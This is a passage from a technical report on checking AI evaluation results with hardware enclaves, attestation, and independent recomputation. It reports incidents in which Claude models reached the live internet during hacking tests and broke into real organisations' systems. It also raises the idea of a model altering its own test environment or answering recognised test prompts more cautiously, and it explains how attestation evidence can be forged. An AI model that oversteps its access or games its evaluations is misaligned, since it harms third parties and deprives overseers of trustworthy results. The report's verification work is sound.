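The difference comes from the encrypted link between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but every instruction from the CPU crosses the link. Normally, the software records the hundreds of operations for each token and replays them with a single instruction. The tool can't copy out the model's activity during a replay, so the CPU has to issue the operations one at a time, and the link delays each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning off the recording without attaching the tool, and the overhead was almost as high.

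In one set of measurements, turning off the recording increased a task's running time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds, even without an enclave. Adding the tool and confidential computing increased it to 2.168 seconds. An auditor who needs only the model's answers can avoid nearly all of this slowdown. The figures come from a vendor testing its own product, but even if the true overhead were several times higher, it would be small beside the Nitro prototype's 48-fold overhead.

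In this design, each side keeps its inputs private and both receive evidence of what ran. Controls on outgoing data limit what the auditor can take away. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors therefore know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditor has obtained the hash of the model it wants to test from another source.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a similar arrangement. A standard interface would give evaluators information about a model's internal computations without revealing the weights, and a checkpoint would limit how much of this information left the enclave. The paper calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready" but says the interface still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's results support the "production-ready" label on speed.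 The label is too generous on security if the developer owns the server, because researchers have forged attestation evidence on current Intel processors with cheap equipment.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

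The enclave was a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one H100 GPU. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals. Because a developer may not want to show its inference code to an evaluator, Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides then approve the computation, and the enclave releases the result to the agreed recipients.

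The pilot did not meet all the requirements of this design:

| Design | Pilot |
|---|---|
| Hidden code uses only approved functions | Some of Gemini's proprietary code could be neither inspected nor restricted |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the vendor's firmware | Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system image, because the build uses private signing keys |
| Each side verifies the evidence itself | Google's services sign and verify the evidence |

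Google therefore developed the model, ran the server, supplied code that nobody outside could check, and judged the evidence. The technical report discloses all of this, and says that AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. A cloud company can attack the memory of its own machines without Intel's help, so the report underestimates it by arguing that it would have to collude with a chip manufacturer to defeat the enclave. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which was not supposed to see the questions.

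*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. More accurately, seeing them would have taken Google some effort. This is still an improvement on a promise not to keep logs, because accidental leaks are a large part of the problem, and a prompt that is readable only inside the enclave is unlikely to end up in a training set by mistake.

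The pilot provides less support for using enclaves to prove a score. The technical report gives no scores, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves, so evidence from the hardware could not cover the marking. The restriction on hidden code protects only secrecy, because code that can't send anything out could still recognise a test prompt and make the model answer it more cautiously.

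Medical researchers are using the same technology for a similar purpose. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that the two organisations now offer a service for testing medical models on patient data without exposing the models or the data. Hospitals mainly want to keep patient records private, which is closer to what the pilot achieved than to what a regulator needs when the developer has a stake in the score.

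### What the signature has to cover

Schnabl and colleagues came closest to a complete claim about a score, with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Other inputs can change a score just as much. A claim that covers them looks like this:

claim = ( H(weights), H(test code), H(questions), H(system prompt), sampling settings, tool access, n, result )

evidence = Sign( attestation key; m, H(claim) )

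The evidence has room only for the claim's hash, so the enclave sends the claim along with it. The list of tools and the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses its words, are short enough to state in full. Stating them is better than hashing them because a reader can then judge whether they are sensible.

| Field | What goes unnoticed if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Weights | Another model took the test, perhaps one trained to be unusually cautious |
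| Test code, including the software that runs the model | The marking was more lenient, or a filter removed bad answers |
| Questions | Someone replaced the hard questions or left them out |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | The model had instructions to refuse anything doubtful, which customers' copies don't have |
| Sampling settings | The model had several attempts at each question, or a length limit cut off the harmful part of an answer |
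| Tool access | The model could look up the answers online, or lacked a tool that makes the real product more dangerous |
| Nonce | The evidence comes from an old run |
| Result | The developer can report any score it likes |

Even honest people can easily overlook some of these effects. The Attestable Audits prototype capped answers on the toxicity test at 256 tokens and skipped any prompt that exceeded the model's input limit. Changing the input limit would change which questions the model had to answer, but the hash of the question file would stay the same.

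If the test code is part of the enclave's image, the measurement m already covers it. The test code must calculate the hashes for the other fields from the data it uses. If it copies a hash from a file the developer supplies, the signature proves only that the developer supplied that file.

One signature has to cover all the fields, because otherwise a developer can combine statements from different runs. Suppose it tests the same weights twice. With a system prompt that makes the model refuse almost everything, the score is 91. With the prompt that customers get, it is 71. If the enclave signs the score and the system prompt separately, the developer can publish

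from the first run: Sign( weights, score 91 )

from the second run: Sign( weights, customers' prompt )

The statements from the two runs are both true, but together they suggest a result that never occurred. Including a nonce in each statement exposes the mismatch only if the runs used different nonces and someone compares them. A single signature over the whole claim prevents parts of different runs from being combined this way.

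Trail of Bits believes that WhatsApp's developers could have used negative testing, in which engineers deliberately make components misbehave and see what happens, to catch many of the flaws the firm found. An auditor could do the same for an evaluation by changing one field at a time and checking that the verifier rejects the evidence. If the verifier accepts the evidence after the system prompt has been changed, the claim doesn't cover the system prompt.

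### Unmodified and correct

A complete claim shows that nobody altered the test, but the test may have been wrong from the start, as in several incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. The same outside partner built all four evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

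If the partner had run these tests in an enclave, every attestation check would have passed while the model was breaking into real systems. The measurement would have matched because nobody had tampered with the software. The evidence would have included an accurate hash of the wrong settings if the mistake was in a settings file, and would not have covered a mistake in a router or firewall outside the machine.

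A field for tool access would help if someone had written down beforehand that the test must have no internet connection, and if the test code then tried to connect and reported the result. Someone who knows what the test requires must compare the result with that requirement, because a connection can be deliberate, and a hash of the network settings can't show whether it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents with one at the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), in which Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had connected it deliberately.

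Marking rules raise the same difficulty even when there has been no accident. The Llama model's score of 51.4% on MMLU counts an answer as wrong if the software can't tell which option the model chose. If the software ignores those answers, the score is 57.4%. An enclave could sign either score without any tampering. A regulator has to read the marking code to know which rule it is accepting and decide whether that rule suits the purpose of the test.

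Attestation can still help investigators after an incident. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did during each test. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, so the company later scanned about 481 million. If the result field includes a hash of the full transcript, investigators can check that their copy is original and complete. They still have to read it, or have software read it, to find out what went wrong.

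Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. But a launch measurement stays the same when software inside the enclave changes, so another mechanism would have to detect such changes.

### Runs that nobody reports

TikTok's ManaTEE runs lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source test program, in an enclave. TikTok promotes it as an answer to developers faking, modifying or cherry-picking results. An enclave is well suited to preventing faking and modification, but cherry-picking is harder to prevent because each piece of evidence describes only one run.

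Chance alone gives a developer something to choose from. The three CPU runs in the Attestable Audits study used the same quantised model and scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU, a variation that the researchers attribute to random sampling. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but they suggest a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average exceed the model's true average by

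1.54 × 2 ≈ 3 points

A developer can gain more by testing different versions of a model. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading AI company had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published the best one. If each variant had run in an enclave, the published variant's attestation would still have been valid.

The regulator has to record each run before it starts, because neither the enclave nor a public log of results can provide a reliable count. The enclave can't detect runs in other enclaves, and the host controls the enclave's network connection, so it can block a bad result before it reaches the log. The regulator could issue and publish a nonce for every planned run, then treat any nonce without a result as a run that someone stopped or hid.

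A developer could still give one nonce to ten enclaves and report the best run. Secret questions can prevent this. In both the Attestable Audits protocol and Google DeepMind's pilot, the evaluator sends its questions only after it has checked the enclave. If it encrypts them with one enclave's public key and never sends them again, the other nine enclaves can't read them. The approved test code must also run the questions only once. In PySyft's design, whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off at any time. A developer acting as host could therefore stop a run that was going badly, but the evaluator would notice that no result had arrived.

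No such scheme is enough when the questions are public. The developer can run the test privately outside the enclave as often as it likes, and ask for an official run only when it has a version that does well. An attested score on a public benchmark is evidence of what one chosen version can do, but not of how many others the developer discarded. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem as long as the host can't read the enclave's memory.

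### The model that people use

A regulator usually cares about a score because the public will use the model. If the developer tests one set of weights and then sells access to another, the evidence remains valid but doesn't apply to the product. The third stage of the Attestable Audits protocol is the only part of these trials that addresses this problem directly, by letting each user check the hash of the model that answers. The developer must serve every such user from an enclave, which is no longer unreasonable now that the overhead on GPUs is 5–7%.

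When the full model is too large for the audit enclave, the protocol lets the developer have a quantised copy tested and offer the full model to users. The first stage proves that the copy was made from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues say that this lets the developer convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. But the hashes don't show that the two models behave alike, and in their own results the quantised model did clearly worse on MMLU than the 16-bit one. A similar gap on a test of dangerous knowledge would make the full model look safer than it is. Enclaves can now use several GPUs, so a regulator should insist on testing the full model.

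Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference distinguishes AI chips with built-in enclave support from those that need a bridge to an enclave on a CPU. A developer whose usual chips lack built-in support may also have to adapt its software for the evaluation, in which case the regulator tests the adapted version.

Sometimes the difference is deliberate. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking included in its released products. The company calls this standard for cybersecurity evaluations, and it makes sense for learning what a model could do once someone gets past the safeguards. A customer who wants to know how the released product behaves needs a different test. The claim should therefore list the safeguards as part of the code that runs the model, so that nobody can present a score for one configuration as a score for the other.

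If a developer doesn't serve a model from enclaves, the regulator can only check indirectly whether the public service runs the model that was tested. It could send the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and the public service, with sampling as deterministic as possible, and compare the answers. Large differences would reveal a substitution. Close agreement would be weaker evidence, because the developer could route the regulator's prompts to the tested model and everyone else's to another. Small numerical differences between machines can also change some answers even when the weights are identical.

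## Checking one evaluation on several vendors' hardware

A regulator can combine vendors' hardware in series or in parallel. In series, one run depends on several vendors' chips, as when a confidential VM on an Intel processor sends the model's calculations to an NVIDIA GPU. A failure in either chip can invalidate the score. In parallel, the whole evaluation runs again on another vendor's machine, and the regulator compares the results.

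Evaluations of large models are usually in series whether or not anyone planned it, because an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode needs a confidential VM on a CPU to configure it and send it data. Suppose the CPU's protection fails with probability 0.10 and the GPU's with probability 0.05, independently. The run is then unsound with probability

1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

which is worse than for either chip alone.

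### Borrowed GPU evidence

Chuang and colleagues found in TEE.fail that genuine GPU evidence doesn't expose a false CPU. They tested dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in TDX. They forged TDX evidence with their stolen Intel key and presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were in their own machine. They passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation while running a notebook server and a chatbot interface outside any enclave.

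The borrowed evidence was genuine, but nothing in it identified a confidential VM. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's system by intercepting messages between its software and an H100 (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The report they describe contains 64 measurement records and a block that identifies the GPU's firmware and driver. A developer with a stolen Intel key could therefore run an altered model on unprotected machines, forward the regulator's nonce to one genuine GPU, and return that GPU's evidence with a forged quote.

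### What would tie a GPU to a confidential VM

Before a VM uses the GPU, the NVIDIA driver inside the VM sets up an encrypted session with it through SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. Let T be the record of that key exchange. A proper tie would put its hash in both pieces of evidence:

CPU evidence = Sign( m, n, H(T) )

GPU evidence = Sign( GPU measurements, n, H(T) )

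The verifier would accept the pair only if the hashes matched. Evidence from a GPU working for another VM would contain a different T. As with attested TLS, each side would have to compute the hash from its own session and never sign one that an outsider supplied.

SPDM supplies the session but not these matching statements. In the system that Gu and colleagues studied, the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys from one shared secret, so the VM can tell which GPU it is using. A remote verifier has to rely on the VM for this, which is reasonable if the CPU's evidence is sound and the measured software checks the GPU before loading the model. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes such a design from Tinfoil, whose boot program checks the attached GPUs and adds the result to the report that the CPU signs. Someone with a stolen CPU key can forge that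 result.

TDISP, a newer standard, lets a device read and write a VM's private memory directly once the VM has accepted it, while the processor keeps other devices out. AMD writes that any TDISP-capable device "can be securely bound to an SEV-SNP guest". This strengthens the tie between the device and the VM inside the machine, but the remote verifier still learns about it only through the VM's evidence. Support for TDISP has also been slow to arrive. Gu and colleagues report that in early 2026, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both still passed encrypted data through a shared buffer, and that Linux had only just gained its first support for encrypting the link and authenticating the device.

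NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, left traffic between GPUs unencrypted for speed, so a developer who owned the server might observe or alter a model's intermediate results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with newer Blackwell GPUs that encrypts those links too. The next generation, Rubin, was still to come when Red Hat (2026) listed the supported GPUs in May.

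Encryption also doesn't keep the host out entirely. Gu and colleagues found that a host in the H100 system could alter unencrypted pointers in the command queues and so reorder, repeat or drop some management commands. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) therefore goes too far, at least for the H100 system, when it presents SPDM as removing the need to trust the host's operating system for traffic between CPU and accelerator. Gu and colleagues couldn't assess CUDA, the closed software that carries the weights and the calculations.

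Combined attestation services can make it easy to overlook the missing tie between the CPU's evidence and the GPU's. Intel Trust Authority checks the CPU's evidence, sends the GPU's to NVIDIA, and returns both verdicts in one signed token (Intel, 2026). The client collects the two pieces of evidence independently, and Intel's architecture allows the GPU to be on a remote server, so the single signature doesn't show that both pieces came from the same machine.

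*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a 2026 draft by Kostal, Yeluri and other engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, includes an optional field for recording whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field can be "true", "false" or "unknown". A regulator should accept only "true", and should also ask how the verifier established it, because the field's definition doesn't specify a method. The draft also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly, so it doesn't cover the usual way of splitting a large model across several GPUs.

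Even a perfect tie would not make a run with forged CPU evidence trustworthy. Someone with a stolen key could connect a fake VM to a genuine GPU, record the correct T and sign it. They would need their own GPU, because they could not borrow evidence from someone else's, but the score could still be false.

### Repeating the evaluation on another vendor's machine

Running the evaluation in parallel can catch such a forgery if the regulator requires matching results from every vendor's machine, because a developer would then have to falsify all the results. If the regulator accepts a valid result from any one machine, the developer can choose the least secure. Either way, each added machine receives another copy of the weights and questions, which can leak from any of the machines.

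Suppose each of two machines fails with probability 0.10, where failing means that an attacker can both read its secrets and falsify its evidence. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. At least one fails with probability

1 − 0.90² = 0.19

Now suppose that 0.08 of each machine's 0.10 comes from a single cause that affects both. When that cause is absent, each machine fails with probability r, where

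0.08 + 0.92 × r = 0.10

so r is about 0.022. Both machines fail with probability 0.08 + 0.92 × r², which is still about 0.08.

| | Independent failures | 0.08 from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A false score passes on one machine | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A false score passes when both must agree | 0.01 | about 0.08 |
| A false score passes when either is enough | 0.19 | about 0.12 |
| Weights or questions leak from at least one | 0.19 | about 0.12 |

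These probabilities are invented, but the pattern is general. If the machines fail independently, adding the second one cuts the risk of a false score to a tenth and nearly doubles the risk of a leak. With the shared cause, it cuts the risk of a false score by only a fifth and raises the risk of a leak by a fifth.

Deterministic memory encryption is a shared cause of failure in Intel's and AMD's server enclaves. Chuang and colleagues call it one of the fundamental issues with server enclaves, and they used the same kind of interposer against both vendors' processors. They read secrets on both but forged attestation only on Intel. Other researchers have forged AMD attestation evidence in other ways, so a regulator shouldn't treat the two vendors' failures as independent for either secrecy or integrity.

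Both attestations can also fail because the same party possesses both machines. A developer that owns them can attach an interposer to each, so using a second vendor's hardware adds much less assurance than it would if an unrelated host held the second machine.

The GPU may be another. An AMD server and an Intel server usually both rely on NVIDIA GPUs. If each CPU fails independently with probability 0.10 and a flaw in the GPUs would spoil both runs with probability 0.05, then both runs fail with probability

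0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

Most of the remaining risk then comes from the GPU the two machines have in common. Replacing it with another vendor's accelerator would remove this source of risk but make the answers harder to compare.

### When two chips should give identical answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and adds 10, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 10 + 0.4 rounds to 10, and adding 0.4 again still gives 10. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10 + 0.8, which rounds to 11. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and how it groups them depends on the chip and the program.

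This is often mistaken for randomness. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models repeatedly on several types of NVIDIA GPU with ordinary software, and got identical results to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same:

| What changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU model | None |
| The text of other requests processed in the same batch | None |
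| The number of requests in the batch | Usually different; no difference when reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | Internal values differed by 1–5% |
| The GPU model | Different |

The exceptions were a few models with weights stored as integers. Their software let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finished, so even repeated runs on one GPU gave different results.

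A regulator should therefore expect an exact match if the developer records the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step, and avoids that kind of addition. Only the batch size changes during a run, and recording it takes one number per step. If the model chooses words at random, both machines also need the same random seed. The regulator should supply the seed, since a developer could otherwise try many and keep one that gives a favorable result.

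Two vendors' chips won't normally produce matching results when each runs its own software. But Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates an NVIDIA GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. For one component of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program reproduced every bit of the results from four GPU models. For the more complicated attention component, it matched all 71 million values compared at a length of 4,000 tokens. A regulator could use such a program on an AMD or Intel processor to check an NVIDIA run exactly.

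So far the program handles only NVIDIA's rounding and "dense" models. Most leading models instead route each token through a few of many specialised parts. Cankaya inspected the code for one such model and found no new kind of arithmetic, which makes it plausible that the program could be extended to these models but doesn't demonstrate it.

Developers can also use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites one version that reduced throughput by about 20% and a later one from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that had little overhead. Neither slowdown would be a problem for an evaluation.

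### Setting a tolerance when they don't match

The underlying differences can be tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The values differed by about 0.0000002 between x86 and ARM processors, and by about 0.0001 when the batch size changed on a GPU working at 16-bit precision. With one 8-bit method, they changed by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch.

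A language model can turn a tiny numerical difference between two machines into a large difference in output. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, rounding may decide between them, and the machines then continue from different text. Comparing finished answers would therefore overstate the difference between machines that both ran the evaluation as claimed. It is better to feed both machines the same text, as Cankaya did, and compare the probabilities they assign to each next token.

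The regulator can choose the limit from practice runs:

1. Run the same model honestly on both types of machine, using practice questions and every batch size that the test will allow.
2. Set the limit just above the largest difference, before the real test.
3. Make changes that the test is supposed to catch, such as swapping in a more heavily quantised copy or another system prompt, and confirm that the differences exceed the limit.
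4. Investigate any real result outside the limit, and don't widen the limit afterwards to make the result pass.

For the second step, *Signed but Steerable* similarly looks for the smallest tested tolerance that accepted every honest embedding. The third step matters because a tolerance that accepts every honest result may also accept dishonest ones. *Exact Embedding Verification on an Edge NPU* (2026) warns that the coarse rounding of quantised chips defeats tolerance-based checks when an attacker controls the values being checked. Its solution is a chip that returns identical bits every time, so no tolerance is needed.

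The final scores need a limit as well. Suppose practice runs show that rounding changes the marks on 10 of 500 questions, with gains and losses equally likely. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of

√10 ≈ 3.2 questions, or about 0.6 percentage points

A one-point gap would be unremarkable, but three points would need another explanation. A developer that controls one machine could still raise that machine's score up to the limit, so the regulator should use the less favourable of the two scores.

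### Recomputation without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya makes the strongest case against relying on enclaves at all in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The draft considers an agreement between rival states in which the party under inspection owns the data centre. Cankaya advises giving low priority to building complex chips that both sides can trust. Researchers have hidden a malicious modification in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can hardly reveal. Arms-control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

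The proposed system records first and checks later:

1. Devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The owner keeps the data and a list of what each part represents.
2. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must produce the matching data inside a sealed room in the data centre.
3. At least three small computer clusters in the room repeat the calculation. The owner trusts one, the verifier another and an outside party the third, and their parts come from different suppliers.
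4. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

In this parallel design, every machine must agree, but each side needs to trust only its own machines and the simple optical parts between them, which both sides can inspect. Neither side has to trust even its own fast AI chips. A small, simple device gives the chips the inputs but withholds the answer that the owner reported, so they can't return a matching answer without doing the work.

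Random checks are efficient because cheating on a large scale leaves many false records. If a fraction p of the records is false, n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records exist. If a developer reported 91 correct answers out of 100 when the model got 71, a fifth of the answers would be false, and ten checks would find at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. One altered answer would be much harder to find, but a single evaluation is small enough to recompute completely.

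If the recording devices cover all the developer's servers, the network records will also include traces of evaluation runs that the developer didn't report, which enclave evidence doesn't reveal.

### What recomputation costs

The calculations are affordable for one evaluation. Consider 500 questions of 6,000 tokens each, including the answers, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, the total is

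2 × 10^11 × 500 × 6,000 = 6 × 10^17 operations

This would take about ten hours on Cankaya's example server CPU, running at 60% of its peak speed. Imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as long, by Cankaya's estimate, so one CPU would need more than four days and 30 CPUs would need a few hours. Recomputing on the original type of GPU would be much faster.

Policing a whole data centre takes more CPUs. Cankaya concludes that "tens to hundreds" are enough, but the article's pessimistic case needs 275, or about 460 at the 60% utilisation it assumes, before the tenfold overhead. With that overhead, the requirement could reach several thousand CPUs, which would still be small compared with a large AI data centre.

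The cost of the physical measures is harder to estimate. Inspectors would have to continuously monitor who enters and what they touch, the cables of the recording devices, and any unusual radio or acoustic signals. They would also take optical parts away for inspection. Cankaya's goal is for the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the complete system. The draft lists basic open questions, including how to install the recording devices, how to power the sealed room safely, and how to tell cheating from a technical fault when a check fails.

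The sealed room also creates a new risk for the developer, because machines controlled by the verifier would process the developer's weights. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room, because they would let the developer prove a calculation correct without giving the verifier's machines any secrets. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 500 questions of that length would take about four and a half days. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet combined them with an exact imitation of a GPU's rounding.

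### Enclaves as one layer

Gloria Z, writing as a MIRI fellow but not on its behalf, argues for keeping enclaves. Companies already sell private AI services that run in them, and an auditor can use much the same check that a customer's app uses. Regulators could build on that work instead of asking companies to install a separate system that earns them nothing. Enclaves can also enforce rules on how a model runs without exposing users' conversations.

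In the same article, Gloria Z concedes most of MIRI's objections. In a treaty, the inspected party has physical access to the chips, and a vendor's home government may have influence over it. A data centre could also run approved work in one confidential VM and hide other work in a second. Gloria Z therefore combines enclaves with random recomputation, measurements of power and network traffic, and timed tests of what a GPU holds in memory. Gloria Z considers the security problems numerous but fixable, though fixing those in memory encryption means waiting for new chips.

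MIRI's argument is strongest when the developer owns the hardware. Someone then has to watch the machines whichever method the regulator uses, and recomputation can expose a false answer even if every attestation key has leaked. But watching a server doesn't reveal what software it runs, and few regulators could build a sealed room for one evaluation. At a neutral host, an enclave protects well against software tampering and keeps the questions and weights apart at little cost.

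The two methods also tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer can forge enclave evidence with probability 0.10, and that ten random recomputations would miss a rise from 71 to 91 with probability 0.11. If these failures are independent, the false score survives both checks with probability

0.10 × 0.11 ≈ 0.01

This holds only if the developer committed to the weights, questions and answers before learning which answers the regulator would check, and if the regulator recomputes them on machines the developer can't touch. If the recomputation runs in another enclave on the developer's premises, one memory interposer design could defeat both checks.
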